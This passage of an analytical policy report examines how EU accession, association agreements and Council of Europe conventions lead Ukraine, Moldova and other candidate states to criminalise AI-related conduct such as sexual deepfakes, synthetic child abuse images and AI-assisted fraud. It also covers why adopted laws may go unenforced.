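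The cut-off date for both countries was 3 June 2026. Directive 2024/1385, which includes a deepfake offence, had been in force for almost two years by then, so both have accepted it, although the deadline for member states to transpose it has not yet passed. They have not accepted the planned child abuse directive, on which the European Parliament and the Council reached a deal nineteen days after the cut-off. If the EU adopts it before the two countries join, they will have to create its new offences for AI tools as well.

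### What the benchmarks require now

The benchmark on convictions explicitly covers cybercrime and child sexual abuse, along with trafficking, drugs, money laundering and terrorism. Prosecutors have to bring cases and win them, so adding a new article to the penal code is not enough. Moldova's ambassador to the EU, Daniela Morari, told Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2026) that the country must fulfil the interim benchmarks in both chapters. Ukraine also had advance notice, since an earlier draft in European Pravda's *EU accession benchmarks for Ukraine on Clusters 1,2,6* has the same condition.

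But either country could meet this benchmark with a series of convictions for password theft and trading abuse images, none of them involving AI. The Chapter 24 interim benchmark on further alignment mentions money laundering and asset freezing but not hacking or child abuse. In Chapter 23, the EU asks for "further progress towards legislative alignment" on gender-based violence, among other subjects. Ukraine could make that progress by improving protection orders and leave the deepfake offence for later.

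The obligation is real but has no near deadline. The EU sets closing benchmarks for these two chapters after a candidate has met the interim ones, as it did for Montenegro in June 2024. The closing benchmarks can demand more, but until the EU sets them, a ministry could postpone a deepfake law without missing any specific benchmark.

The EU has more leverage over candidates' criminal law than over their AI regulation, which falls under Chapter 10. If a candidate falls behind on the rule of law, the EU can hold up the rest of the negotiations. It has no such general power when an AI law is late. As a result, candidates may enact criminal offences that negotiators never discuss as AI policy before they enact the AI rules themselves.

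Fraud against the EU budget is the one piece of criminal law that association clearly exported, but that version is now out of date, and the newer one arrives through accession. The annexes to the association agreements rely on a 1995 convention, which an EU directive replaced in 2017. The Council of the EU invites Moldova to align fully with that directive, and it asks the same of Ukraine.

### The Budapest Convention on cybercrime

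All nine candidate countries were obliged to punish hacking well before they began accession talks on the subject, and in some cases before they had an association agreement. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalise illegal access to computers, interception, and interference with data and systems. Albania became bound by it in 2004, two years before it signed its agreement with the EU. Ukraine ratified it in 2006 and Moldova in 2009.

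The EU's hacking directive covers largely the same offences as the convention, but also requires the maximum sentences to be at least a set length. A candidate country that has properly implemented the convention therefore needs to create few new offences, though it may need to raise some penalties.

The convention also covers two offences relevant to AI that the EU directives cover only in part. Computer-related forgery means altering data so that others will treat it as authentic for legal purposes. This could include using AI to produce a scan of a passport that never existed. Computer-related fraud means causing someone to lose property by manipulating data or a computer system. Using a cloned voice to persuade an accountant to make a payment fits this definition as poorly as it fits the EU's payment fraud directive.

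The Second Additional Protocol, which the EU wants both countries to join, allows investigators in one country to ask a company in another directly for an account holder's identity. It also speeds up cooperation in emergencies, but it creates no offences. Its procedures would help if a suspect had used a foreign image generator. Serbia was the first state to ratify the protocol, in February 2023, even though its EU accession talks were making little progress, which suggests that governments sometimes join these treaties for their own reasons.

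### The Lanzarote Convention on child sexual abuse

Every candidate is also a party to the Lanzarote Convention of 2007. It requires states to punish the production, distribution and possession of child sexual abuse material, which it defines to include depictions of "real or simulated" sexual conduct. *Analysis of the provisions of the Draft Law of Ukraine* (Trewinnard, 2020) explains that the committee monitoring the convention considers its offences to apply whatever technology the offender uses. On that view, no new treaty was needed to cover AI-generated material.

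However, states may opt out of the rule on producing and possessing images when the child does not exist, but not the rule on distributing them. EU law goes slightly further because its exemption for private images is narrower. If a state has used the wider opt-out, joining the EU would make some lawful possession of synthetic images a crime.

Ukraine's experience shows that this convention can influence national law, but slowly. Ukraine ratified it in August 2012. The monitoring committee later found that Ukraine was the only party without a law making companies liable for these crimes. In 2020, the Council of Europe commissioned an expert review of a bill meant to fill this and other gaps. Trewinnard found that the bill would punish possession only if the person had a sexual aim, so it would miss someone who kept images to blackmail the child. The definition of the material also seemed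 too narrow, because it referred to "any image" and might not cover video.

Parliament passed the law in February 2021. According to the Verkhovna Rada, it introduced prison sentences of up to three years for grooming and for possessing abuse material without intending to sell it. It also made companies liable, with penalties that include liquidation. Ukraine applied to join the EU a year later. Its association agreement was already in force when the law passed, but the law's title names the Lanzarote Convention as its source. The law came eight and a half years after Ukraine ratified the convention, which suggests that a monitoring committee can apply little pressure.

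### The Istanbul Convention and sexual deepfakes

The Istanbul Convention of 2011, on violence against women, requires states to criminalise rape, stalking, forced marriage and several other acts. Eight of the nine EU candidate countries are parties. The exception is Türkiye, which was the first country to ratify the convention and withdrew in 2021.

The convention has no offence of publishing intimate images. Its expert body recommended in 2021 that states treat non-consensual images, including deepfakes, as a form of sexual harassment. But the recommendation is not binding, and the convention allows "criminal or other legal" sanctions for sexual harassment, so a state could comply by letting the victim sue. Directive 2024/1385 requires states to make publishing the images it covers a crime. The convention is stricter than the directive on rape. It requires states to punish sex without consent,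 while the directive contains no such offence and instead requires measures to prevent rape, including raising awareness that sex without consent is a crime.

The accession process can also lead a country to ratify a convention it has neglected. Ukraine signed the Istanbul Convention in 2011 but did not ratify it for more than ten years, largely because churches and conservative politicians opposed it. Parliament approved it on 20 June 2022, three days before EU leaders made Ukraine a candidate. The convention's offences come from the Council of Europe, but the timing of the vote is hard to explain without Ukraine's bid to join the EU. The EU itself joined the convention in 2023, so the parts within its powers are now EU law too.

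A state can adopt such rules without joining the treaty that contains them. In 2020, Kosovo's parliament wrote the Istanbul Convention into the constitution, although Kosovo could not join the convention in the ordinary way because it was not a member of the Council of Europe. It had still not been admitted by 2025.

### The AI convention and the human rights court

The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and to address the risks from private companies' use of it. It does not require parties to create any criminal offences, so Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, which have all signed it, could comply fully without changing their penal codes.

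The European Convention on Human Rights may matter more. Trewinnard cites Strasbourg case law that states must protect children effectively from sexual abuse, and that only criminal law can do this. In 2021 the court extended similar reasoning to adults online in *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)*, where the authorities had done too little for a woman whose former partner published intimate photographs of her. It could apply the same reasoning to convincing fake images. The court's judgments bind the state concerned, unlike an expert body's recommendations, but a victim has to bring a case first and usually waits years for the result.

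| Convention | What states must punish | Candidates that are parties | Closest EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest (2001) | Hacking, computer-related forgery and fraud, child abuse material | All nine | 2013/40; partly 2019/713 and 2011/93 |
| Lanzarote (2007) | Child sexual abuse, grooming, abuse material | All nine | 2011/93 |
| Istanbul (2011) | Rape, stalking, forced marriage and other violence | All except Türkiye | 2024/1385 |
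| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Nothing | Signatories include Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine | None |

### Which route matters for which offence

The more closely an offence concerns AI, the more its adoption by non-member states depends on the EU accession process. Older offences cover AI only because their definitions don't specify a technique, and they come mainly from the Council of Europe.

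| Offence | Association agreement | Accession | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, with or without AI | Cooperation only | Full alignment and a record of convictions | Main source |
| Realistic synthetic abuse images | Cooperation at most | Narrows the permitted exemptions | Main source, with an opt-out for some possession |
| Building AI tools for abuse material | None | Main source, once the EU adopts the new directive | No specific offence |
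| Publishing sexual deepfakes of adults | None | Main source | Non-binding recommendation |
| Fraud against the EU budget | Duty to approximate for Ukraine and Moldova | Updates the duty | Minor role |

The fourth premise, that the EU's requirement to criminalise AI-related conduct also reaches states outside it, is only partly true. Candidates must have the offences in their law when they join, and the EU can press them to act sooner. For a country with only an association agreement, the requirement covers none of the offences in the table except budget fraud, which has no particular connection with AI. Albania's Article 70 might slightly qualify this conclusion, on the broad reading of "Community".

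Georgia's accession process has stalled, which makes it a useful test here too. It is a party to the Budapest, Lanzarote and Istanbul conventions, so it must still punish hacking and the distribution of child sexual abuse images. But nothing in its relations with the EU effectively requires it to punish sexual deepfakes of adults. If Georgia creates that offence anyway, the more likely causes are domestic politics or the Council of Europe.

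The claim that association agreements export AI-related criminal law is therefore wrong as it stands. The mistake is easy to make because most of the countries concerned have an association agreement, have applied for EU membership and have joined the Council of Europe conventions, and their governments describe all three as European integration. A claim that candidacy has this effect would be much easier to defend, but it would cover fewer countries and would no longer apply to any country that gave up on joining.

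## National bills on AI-related crime compared with the EU texts

Ukraine has to align its criminal law fully with the EU's before it joins, so changes to its penal code should show whether candidacy leads countries to adopt AI-related offences. Bill 15294, on pornography, would affect sexual deepfakes, and bill 15379 would add AI to the law on fraud. Both date from the summer of 2026, and members of parliament drafted them rather than the ministries that run the accession talks.

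### How bill 15294 came about

Article 301 of Ukraine's Criminal Code makes it a crime to sell or distribute pornography, or to make or store it for that purpose, even if everyone involved is a consenting adult. The state nevertheless taxes Ukrainians who earn money on OnlyFans, a subscription site where many people sell sexual content. Prosecutors opened 2,368 pornography cases in the first half of 2025, 20% more than a year earlier, according to Komersant's *Deepfake, OnlyFans, and privacy* (2025).

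Yaroslav Zheleznyak, a member of parliament from the Holos party, tried to change this with bill 12191. Perepechko's *The Verkhovna Rada Law Enforcement Committee supported the draft law* reports that the bill would have kept criminal liability for child pornography, extreme material such as violent pornography, and non-consensual pornography, including deepfakes. Parliament rejected it on 28 May 2026. It received 207 of the 226 votes it needed, according to 112.ua's *Ukraine's Parliament Makes Third Attempt at Child Protection and Adult Content Legislation*.

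Six days later Zheleznyak and his colleagues registered bill 15294. It repeats the earlier bill's provisions on adult content (VolynPost) but adds harsher penalties for crimes against children. Its title mentions only child pornography. The bill passed its first reading on 14 July by 231 votes to 8, with three abstentions (Meduza's *Ukraine’s parliament passes bill decriminalizing adult pornography*). Another 55 members did not vote.

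Bill 12191 has therefore failed, but most of its content is now in bill 15294. Parliament began preparing the new bill for its second reading after the July vote, according to Shevchuk (2026), *Parliament has backed the decriminalisation of pornography at first reading*. Members can still amend the bill at that stage, and its passage is not certain because it received only five more votes than it needed at first reading.

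### Sexual deepfakes of adults

Parliament's law enforcement committee recommended the bill on 1 July. According to the committee's summary, the new Article 301 would criminalise making, selling or distributing pornographic images "without the consent of the person depicted". The penalty would be a fine of 85,000 to 170,000 hryvnias, probation, or up to five years in prison or in an open institution.

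The committee's summary does not mention AI or deepfakes. In *Decriminalizing Adult Pornography Without Decriminalizing Pornographic Deepfakes* (2026), the Centre of Policy and Legal Reform (CPLR), a Ukrainian think tank, reads the clause as covering deepfakes. In *Reforming Criminal Law Measures to Combat the Sexual Exploitation of Children* (2026), Pietkov and Yunin think it is mostly about "revenge porn", where someone publishes genuine images of a former partner.

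The clause can cover both. A court would probably hold that the person "depicted" in a deepfake is the one viewers recognise, because that person is the victim, even if a defence lawyer argued that it is the person whose body is shown. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding a few words. Bill 14165, which another group of members submitted in 2025 and Zheleznyak later joined, would have done so with a separate article that names deepfakes and content created by AI.

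Distributing a pornographic deepfake is already a crime in Ukraine, because distributing any pornography is. The bill would lift the general ban but keep the protection for people who did not consent, so the consent clause would not create a wholly new offence.

Ukrainian law currently criminalises making pornography only if the maker intends to sell or distribute it. The clause's one addition would be to criminalise making it without the consent of the person depicted, even if the maker has no such intent. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop would therefore commit an offence, though EU law does not require states to punish him.

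The word "pornographic" could cause more trouble. Nudification apps usually produce a picture of a woman standing naked, which a court might consider merely erotic. Pietkov and Yunin agree with another Ukrainian scholar that the law lacks workable criteria for telling lawful from criminal material. If courts read "pornographic" narrowly, the Ukrainian offence would have much the same gap as the EU directive on violence against women.

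"Distribution" also has a narrow meaning. CPLR points out that it means making content available to a group or an undefined number of people, not giving it to one person. If a woman sends her boyfriend an intimate photograph and he later forwards it to her employer, he did not make it without her consent, and he may not have distributed it. The EU directive probably doesn't cover this case either.

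### AI-generated images of children

Bill 15294 does not change the definition of child pornography, which is in a note to Article 156-1 of the Criminal Code. The bill amends only Articles 301 to 303. A Ukrainian law firm quotes the definition in *Ukraine* (2025), a legal questionnaire from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The definition covers any depiction of real or simulated sexual conduct that shows a child or "a person who looks like a child".

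The same firm found no specific definition of computer-generated material in Ukrainian law. The existing words probably cover a realistic AI picture of a child who never existed, but a defendant could argue that a generated figure is not a "person". The EU's 2011 directive avoids this argument by naming "realistic images" separately. The Ukrainian definition may be wider than the directive's in one respect, because it does not require the picture to be realistic and could cover some drawings.

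Article 156-1 came from the 2021 law that implemented the Lanzarote Convention, so Ukraine had a rule that covers most synthetic abuse images before it applied to join the EU and before good image generators existed. Lytvynov and Cherevko, two Ukrainian criminal lawyers, describe the country's legal response as quick but fragmented in their 2025 article on AI-generated child pornography, and they think this fragmentation creates loopholes.

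The bill would mainly lengthen sentences for offences involving child abuse material. SUD.UA's *Ukrainians will be allowed to exchange intimate photos and videos in messengers* (2026) reports that the maximum for some acts would rise from three years to five, and for others from six to seven. The most serious cases would carry sentences of ten to fifteen years. These include offences by organised groups and by parents, guardians, teachers or doctors responsible for the child.

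The EU did not require any of these increases, because Ukrainian law already exceeded the minimums in the 2011 directive. The directive's planned replacement will raise several of those minimums, but the sponsors do not give this as their reason for the increases.

CPLR objects that some of the new penalties are disproportionate. Repeated possession of child pornography would carry a heavier penalty than intentional homicide, and the same penalty as forcing a child under 14 to take part in making it. CPLR also found drafting errors. Distributing child pornography would be an offence under both Article 301 and Article 301-1, with different penalties. The paragraph on showing pornography to children under 14 refers to "sale and distribution", so read literally, it would apply only to someone who did both.

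### The bill beside the EU directives

The comparison below covers the bill as parliament approved it at first reading and the parts of the Criminal Code it would leave unchanged.

| Element | EU rule | Ukrainian law with bill 15294 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing genuine images of adults | Crime if the images are intimate or sexually explicit and there is no consent | Crime if the images are pornographic and there is no consent | Match for explicit images; possible gap for simple nudity |
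| Publishing manipulated images of adults | Crime if the person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities | The same clause, without mention of AI or manipulation | Probable match |
| Making such images without sharing them | No requirement | Crime if there is no consent | Further than required |
| Harm to the victim | Publication must be likely to cause serious harm | No such condition | Further than required |
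| Threatening to publish in order to coerce | Crime | Not in the bill; coercing an adult into making pornography would be a separate crime | Gap, except where extortion or another general offence applies |
| Maximum sentence for these offences | At least 1 year | 5 years | Further than required |
| Realistic images of a child who does not exist | Crime | Existing definition covers "a person who looks like a child" | Probable match |
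| Maximum sentence for possessing child abuse material | At least 1 year | 3 years now, 5 under the bill | Further than required |
| Maximum sentence for producing it | At least 3 years | At least 6 years now, more under the bill | Further than required |
| Building AI tools to make it | Crime under the planned directive | Nothing specific | Not yet required |

The EU rules for adults come from Directive 2024/1385, and the current rules for children come from Directive 2011/93. The clearest gap in Ukrainian law concerns threats. Extortion law there applies when a man demands money for not publishing a deepfake. If he instead demands that his former girlfriend come back to him, a prosecutor would have to find another article to charge him under.

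The bill's drafters were probably not working from the EU directives, or they would have noticed this gap, since the duty to punish threats is in the same article as the one on deepfakes. Their definition also differs from the EU wording. SUD.UA reports that the bill aims to improve the protection of children in line with the Lanzarote Convention. Pietkov and Yunin trace the bill's harsher penalties for parents, teachers and others in charge of a child to Article 28 of the convention.

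The timing doesn't suggest that the EU prompted the bill either. Zheleznyak registered it on 3 June, nine days before the EU adopted its common position on Ukraine's criminal law. By then, Ukraine had told the EU that it planned to align with EU rules on child abuse and violence against women, but the sponsors present the bill as an attempt to finish a domestic reform that had just failed.

### What the sponsors want and what critics fear

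Zheleznyak argues that the state should punish real crimes and leave consenting adults alone. He calls Article 301 a Soviet leftover and, in a post quoted by Pietkov and Yunin, a feeding trough for dishonest police officers. Meduza reports that the bill's sponsors told the Ukrainian press that fighting such corruption was one of their aims. Zheleznyak also says the current law lets the state punish people for keeping nude photographs on their own phones. This seems overstated, since storing the material is a crime only if the person means to sell or distribute it, though the police may not always respect that limit.

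Pietkov and Yunin add that the interior minister supported bill 15294 and that his ministry had almost no comments on it. But the news report they cite is from 26 May, eight days before Zheleznyak registered the bill. The minister must have been talking about bill 12191, which parliament rejected two days later.

The sharpest criticism comes from the European Network of Migrant Women (2026), a women's rights organisation in Brussels. In a letter sent to three committees of the European Parliament two days after the vote, it supports the stronger protection of children but wants the Ukrainian parliament to reject the bill, or at least to remove everything that legalises commercial pornography. It argues that trafficking and coercion can go undetected in a legal industry, and that war and displacement make Ukrainian women especially vulnerable to both.

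The network considers the bill inconsistent with the EU's directives on trafficking and on violence against women, and with the Digital Services Act. None of these laws requires a state to ban pornography made by consenting adults, and most member states allow it. The network is right that the bill lacks a system for quickly removing non-consensual images, which Directive 2024/1385 requires. Such a system would fit better in a platform law than in the penal code, but Ukraine had not adopted a platform law by June 2026. Until it does, a deepfake could stay online even after the person who posted it is convicted.

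The consent clause, which the letter does not mention, addresses part of the letter's criticism. The network warns, for example, that sexualised images of abused civilians and prisoners of war have circulated online as propaganda. Distributing such images would remain a crime under the bill if they are pornographic, because the people in them did not consent.

The network also asks the European Parliament's committees to seek a Commission assessment of whether the bill is compatible with Ukraine's accession commitments. Candidacy can thus affect a criminal law written for other reasons. An organisation that loses a vote in Ukraine's parliament can take its case to the EU institutions, and if the Commission takes an interest, Ukrainian members of parliament have a reason to look at the directives before the second reading. CPLR, which supports decriminalisation, relies instead on a 2021 resolution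 of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that calls for free and informed consent from everyone shown in pornography.

### Bill 15379 on fraud with AI

By contrast, a bill of 3 July 2026 by three members of Ukraine's ruling party, Serhiy Kuzminykh, Olena Kryvoruchkina and Heorhiy Mazurashu, names AI directly. It would amend Article 190 of the Criminal Code, on fraud. Part 4 of that article punishes fraud more severely if it is on a large scale or involves unlawful computer operations. The bill would add unlawful operations using AI systems to these grounds, as dev.ua's *Ukraine wants to criminalize fraud using AI and deepfakes* explains, and define an AI system in a note to the article.

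In its *Informational Reference on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2026), the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, argues that existing law already does what the bill's sponsors want. Article 190 punishes anyone who obtains property by deception, whatever the method, so the researchers see no need for a separate offence for deepfakes, chatbots or telephone calls. They add that the bill's title refers to criminalising fraudulent acts, while its text only adjusts terminology. The paper is not parliament's official position, and parliament does not have to follow it.

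The Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada is concerned about defining AI in the Criminal Code. It says Ukraine will need a special law on AI to align with the EU, and that law will contain the AI Act's definition. The Criminal Code might then define the same term differently, which would conflict with the principle of legal certainty. It suggests that the Code either refer to the future AI law or use a neutral phrase such as "with the use of artificial intelligence technologies", without a definition.

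Under the bill, an AI system generates "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" from input data, and the AI Act lists the same four kinds of output. The bill's drafters may have taken the list from the act or from the OECD's similar definition. The two definitions otherwise differ, as the AI Act refers to a system's autonomy and its ability to infer how to produce outputs, while the bill refers to "signs of human intellectual activity". That phrase is hard to apply because even a pocket calculator does work that people once considered intellectual.

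Some of the researchers' objections are procedural. The bill would have the government arrange for cybersecurity experts to verify AI-generated content in criminal cases, but the government has no power to decide how courts handle evidence, and no Ukrainian law defines such verification. The researchers also think the sponsors left too little time between the bill's publication and its entry into force.

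EU law does not require a separate offence of AI fraud. The directive on payment fraud does not treat AI as an aggravating circumstance, and it probably does not cover a criminal who uses a cloned voice to persuade an accountant to pay. Ukraine's Article 190 does cover this, so Ukrainian law already goes further than the EU requires on this point. Bill 15379 is therefore a domestic choice, though its vocabulary may come from the EU.

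A higher penalty for using AI could be justified because AI lets one person deceive thousands of victims at once, in their own language and in voices they trust. But the bill's part on AI applies regardless of scale. Depending on how courts read "unlawful operations", someone who used a chatbot to correct the spelling in one fraudulent letter might face a heavier penalty than someone who wrote the letter unaided. Basing the penalty on the number of victims or the amount stolen would address the danger more directly.

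### Criminal codes elsewhere

Other countries in the region show a similar division between images of children and images of adults. On children, several codes had broad wording long before the present generation of AI:

- **Moldova** punishes the production and distribution of images "or other representations" of children in real or simulated sexual activities.
- **Türkiye** has since 2016 punished the use of representational images of children, or of people who look like children, to produce obscene material. The penalty is five to ten years in prison.
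- **Georgia** expressly includes computer-generated sexual scenes in its definition.

All three countries are parties to the Lanzarote Convention, and their codes contain similar ideas. EU accession probably does not explain this similarity, at least for Türkiye and Georgia. Türkiye's accession talks had made little progress for years when it changed its code, and Georgia became a candidate only in December 2023.

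Laws on sexual images of adults are newer. In late 2023, Montenegro made it a crime to share someone's sexually explicit recordings or photographs without consent. It did so before the EU adopted Directive 2024/1385 in May 2024, but after the Commission published its proposal for the directive in March 2022.

Serbia's justice ministry proposed a similar offence in autumn 2024. By then, activists and journalists had exposed Telegram groups in which tens of thousands of men exchanged intimate pictures of women, often without the women's knowledge. Women's organisations had also campaigned for years for a specific offence. The scandal explains the demand for a law better than the accession talks do, because the talks were making little progress. Officials may still have consulted the new EU directive when drafting the proposal.

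The western Balkan states also have a model in neighbouring Croatia, an EU member, which in 2021 created an offence of abusing sexually explicit recordings. The offence covers anyone who uses a computer to make or alter such a recording and then passes it off as genuine. Lawyers in Serbia, Montenegro and Bosnia and Herzegovina can read the Croatian code without a translator, so its wording could reach them sooner than a directive's. It would then be hard to tell whether a national provision came from EU law or Croatian law.

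### Which offences will probably spread

Publishing sexual deepfakes of adults is the AI-related offence that non-member states are most likely to adopt because of the EU. Ukraine, Moldova, Montenegro and Albania must all make it a crime before they join, and after June 2027 their ministries will be able to choose a model from the laws that member states have passed to implement the directive. There is also public demand for such laws, since the images have identifiable victims, and few politicians want to defend the people who make them.

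The wording will probably centre on consent and not mention AI, as in bill 15294. Drafters have good reason to prefer this, because defendants can dispute whether they used a technology that the law names. Parliaments may also go further than the directive by punishing people who make sexual deepfakes but don't share them. They are more likely to overlook the less visible parts of the directive, such as the duty to punish threats. If neither Ukraine nor Moldova has an offence that clearly covers sexual deepfakes by the end of 2029, candidacy will have mattered less than forecast here.

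Most countries in the region already punish synthetic images of child abuse in some form, so changes to the law will mainly raise penalties and clarify definitions. Some parliaments may add the word "computer-generated" or "AI-generated" to make clear that the law covers images of children who do not exist.

The offence of building AI tools for making child abuse material will come later, because candidates will have little reason to hurry while member states themselves have three years to write the new directive into national law. Candidates are still most likely to copy the EU's wording for this offence, because it has to name AI to make sense and few national codes contain anything similar to adapt. Another possible model is Britain, whose government announced a similar offence in February 2025 and which Lytvynov and Cherevko point to as a pioneer.

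Each country will probably continue to decide for itself how to treat fraud committed with AI. Some parliaments will make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance after a widely reported scam, and others will decide, like the Ukrainian researchers, that fraud should be treated the same whether or not it involves AI. Countries will probably also decide for themselves whether to criminalise election deepfakes, which EU law does not require them to do. A country is more likely to legislate on these deepfakes after a disputed election than after opening a negotiating cluster.

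## Why adopted rules may change little

The last premise is that non-member states adopt AI-related offences and enforce them. A parliament can adopt an offence in a few weeks, but to enforce it, the state needs police who can trace an anonymous account, prosecutors willing to bring the case and judges with time to hear it, and it has to keep paying for them. Research on earlier EU candidates gives some idea of when governments do this.

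### Compliance as a bargain

The best-known explanation is the external incentives model, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by conditionality*, used to explain how central and eastern European candidates came to adopt EU rules. The EU sets conditions and offers a reward, and a government complies if the reward is worth more to it than the cost at home. If it refuses, the EU usually just withholds the reward. Four things affect the outcome, according to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*:

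- **The reward:** membership is worth more than association, and a reward next year is worth more than one in ten years.
- **The conditions:** governments respond better when they know exactly what the EU wants and that it will insist on it.
- **Credibility:** the government has to believe both that the EU will pay if it complies and that it won't pay otherwise.
- **The costs:** these include lost votes or power, resistance from groups that can block the change, and a lack of money or skilled staff.

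The model is verbal, but an inequality captures most of it. A government complies if

(p − q) × R > C

where p is the chance of getting the reward after complying, q is the chance of getting it anyway, R is what the reward is worth today and C is the domestic cost. Suppose R is 100 and C is 30. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.1, complying brings an expected gain of 60, so the government complies. If another member state's veto cuts p to 0.3, the gain falls to 20 and the government does not. The same happens if p stays at 0.7 but q rises to 0.5, because the government thinks the EU will admit it in any case.

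War could weaken the pressure on governments to apply the rules they adopt. Minesashvili's *Europeanization in Times of War* describes how Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine led the EU to grant candidate status with unprecedented speed. A government that believes the EU needs it for security reasons may conclude that the EU will accept laws it has only partly applied.

The model may also explain why countries tend to adopt rules faster than they enforce them. An official in Brussels can check the text of a new offence in an afternoon, but would have to follow police and court work for years to see whether anyone applies it. A government can therefore get most of the credit by passing the law, which is a small part of the work.

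### Persuasion and domestic demand

Governments may also adopt EU rules because they have come to think the rules are right, which political scientists call social learning. Or they may be unhappy with the situation at home and borrow a solution from abroad, which is called lesson-drawing. *EU Accession Norms and Incentives* (2019) points out that these motives can reinforce each other, and that accession can push an issue up a government's agenda just by drawing attention to it.

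Serbia's 2019 AI strategy looks more like lesson-drawing (borrowing policies a state finds useful) than a response to EU incentives, because the EU had not yet proposed an AI law. Ukraine's bill on pornography also began as a domestic reform.

The three explanations imply different behavior once the reward is gone. A government that complied only to gain membership should comply less after it joins or gives up hope of joining. A government that was persuaded, or that wanted the rule anyway, should keep complying.

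### What the tests found

In their original project, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compared case studies from many policy areas and several candidate countries. Before the EU offered membership, governments adopted its rules selectively. Afterwards, they adopted them mainly because of the EU's conditions, and persuasion and lesson-drawing mattered mostly where the EU set none. All these countries eventually joined, so the cases could show delays but no lasting failure.

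In their 2017 paper, they look for harder cases by reviewing other scholars' studies of the central and eastern European states after they joined the EU, and of the candidates in the Western Balkans and Türkiye.

| Group and subject | Forecast from the model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| New members, single-market law | Compliance weakens after accession | Most had a better record than most older members in 2008–2015; Poland was the main exception |
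| New members, democracy and the rule of law | Compliance weakens, and more sharply | Serious backsliding in Hungary and Poland, which the EU could not reverse |
| Western Balkans and Türkiye | Slower progress, because the promise of membership is less credible and the costs are higher | Early gains in democracy, then stagnation and decline; steadier gains in administration |

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier acknowledge that the result on single-market law contradicts the model. The result rests on counts of reasoned opinions, the formal warnings that the Commission sends before it takes a state to court, and these counts could miss laws that are adopted but not applied. However, studies of how states apply directives have not found that the new members generally do worse. Members that had built up specialised administrations before accession did better afterwards, which supports setting up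 an AI regulator early.

For the candidates, the paper relies on country scores from Freedom House and the World Bank. Türkiye and North Macedonia improved at first, then slipped back once it was clear that the EU would not reward them soon. This fits the model well, but these are only two countries, and both had other political troubles at the time. In Bosnia and Herzegovina and Kosovo, the reward was distant, complying was burdensome and the state was weak, so it is impossible to tell from their poor results which of these mattered most.

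The model may also need changes for countries further east. *The External Incentives Model Embedded* applies it to Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, and separates the costs of transforming domestic politics from those of regulation. A rule on product testing mainly has regulatory costs, while a rule that lets prosecutors investigate ministers may cause a government to lose power.

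### Data protection on paper and in practice

Non-member states have been copying EU data protection law for longer than any other EU digital law. Serbia passed a law closely modelled on the GDPR in November 2018, and it began to apply in August 2019. The previous data protection commissioner's term ended in December 2018, and parliament took seven months to elect a successor. Kosovo took longer to fill the post, passing its law in 2019 but having no commissioner until 2021.

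The highest possible fine is a simple test of how seriously a company has to take the law.

| Law | Highest fine | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Regulator, in most member states |
| Albania, 2024 law | 2 billion lek (about €20 million) or 4% of turnover | Commissioner |
| Serbia, 2018 law | 2 million dinars (about €17,000) | Court, except for small fixed fines |
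| Ukraine, rules based on its 2010 law | 34,000 hryvnias (about €700) | Court, on the ombudsman's report |

Serbia copied most of the GDPR's duties but not the large fines that make big companies obey them. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the GDPR, about 70,000 times the maximum fine under Serbian law.

The Serbian law still had some effect. Google appointed a representative there in 2020, after a campaign by the SHARE Foundation. In 2019 the commissioner rejected the interior ministry's assessment of a plan to use facial recognition cameras in Belgrade. The government later withdrew two draft police laws that would have given such surveillance a legal basis. Street protests and criticism from abroad probably contributed to the withdrawals, but the law also gave critics a formal way to complain to an official.

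### Cybercrime

Hacking has been a crime in most candidate countries for about two decades. Counts of registered offences are a poor measure of enforcement, because a rise can mean more crime, more reports or more active police. The EU's interim benchmark for Ukraine and Moldova is based on results in court instead, which suggests that at least one of them does not yet have a solid record.

A better Ukrainian penal code would have done little to stop Cl0p, a group that extorts money from companies whose data it steals, since investigators believe that its leaders live in Russia. In June 2021, Ukrainian police working with American and South Korean investigators arrested six people linked to the group. Cl0p kept operating, and in 2023 it took data from more than 2,000 organisations through a flaw in a file-transfer program.

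The state may also break the rules it has adopted. In December 2024, Amnesty International published forensic evidence that Serbian police and intelligence officers had unlocked the phones of journalists and activists and installed spyware on some of them. Unauthorised access to computers had been a crime in Serbia for years, and the country belonged to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The law and the treaty don't help victims much if investigators would have to investigate their own colleagues.

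### Weak regulators and courts

Theories of EU influence are based mostly on central Europe, where administrations were fairly capable. In *The Transformative Power of Europe Reloaded*, Börzel asks whether they also hold for the EU's neighbours further south and east, where institutions are often less effective and less democratic.

Serbia's recent record gives reasons to doubt that adopted rules will be enforced. The European Commission found that the country still lacks a fully functioning regulator for electronic media and a strong record of final convictions for high-level corruption, according to *EU Commission warns of growing pressure on Serbia’s judiciary*, a summary by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS. New laws have also given senior prosecutors more control over their subordinates. Transparency International EU's *2025 Rule of Law Brief* warns that this weakens prosecutors'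 autonomy while they are investigating high-ranking officials. Prosecutors with less autonomy may also be slow to charge well-connected people over deepfakes.

Formal progress can hide such problems. The *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) by NCEU, a network of Serbian civil society groups, found that Serbia had achieved only one of the seven energy reforms assessed. The authorities had certified a gas network operator, but the reform required a single certified operator for the whole country. Something similar could happen with AI if a government formally appointed a regulator but left half of the public sector outside its remit.

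Albania is the best counterexample. The EU made judicial reform central to Albania's accession. Under the reform, investigators checked the assets and background of every judge and prosecutor, and more than half resigned or lost their posts. A new special prosecution office has since brought cases against a former president, a former prime minister and the mayor of Tirana. The accession process can therefore change who gets prosecuted. But the reform took most of a decade, and the loss of so many judges left the courts with a large backlog, which also delays ordinary cases such as online abuse.

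### Hungary's veto

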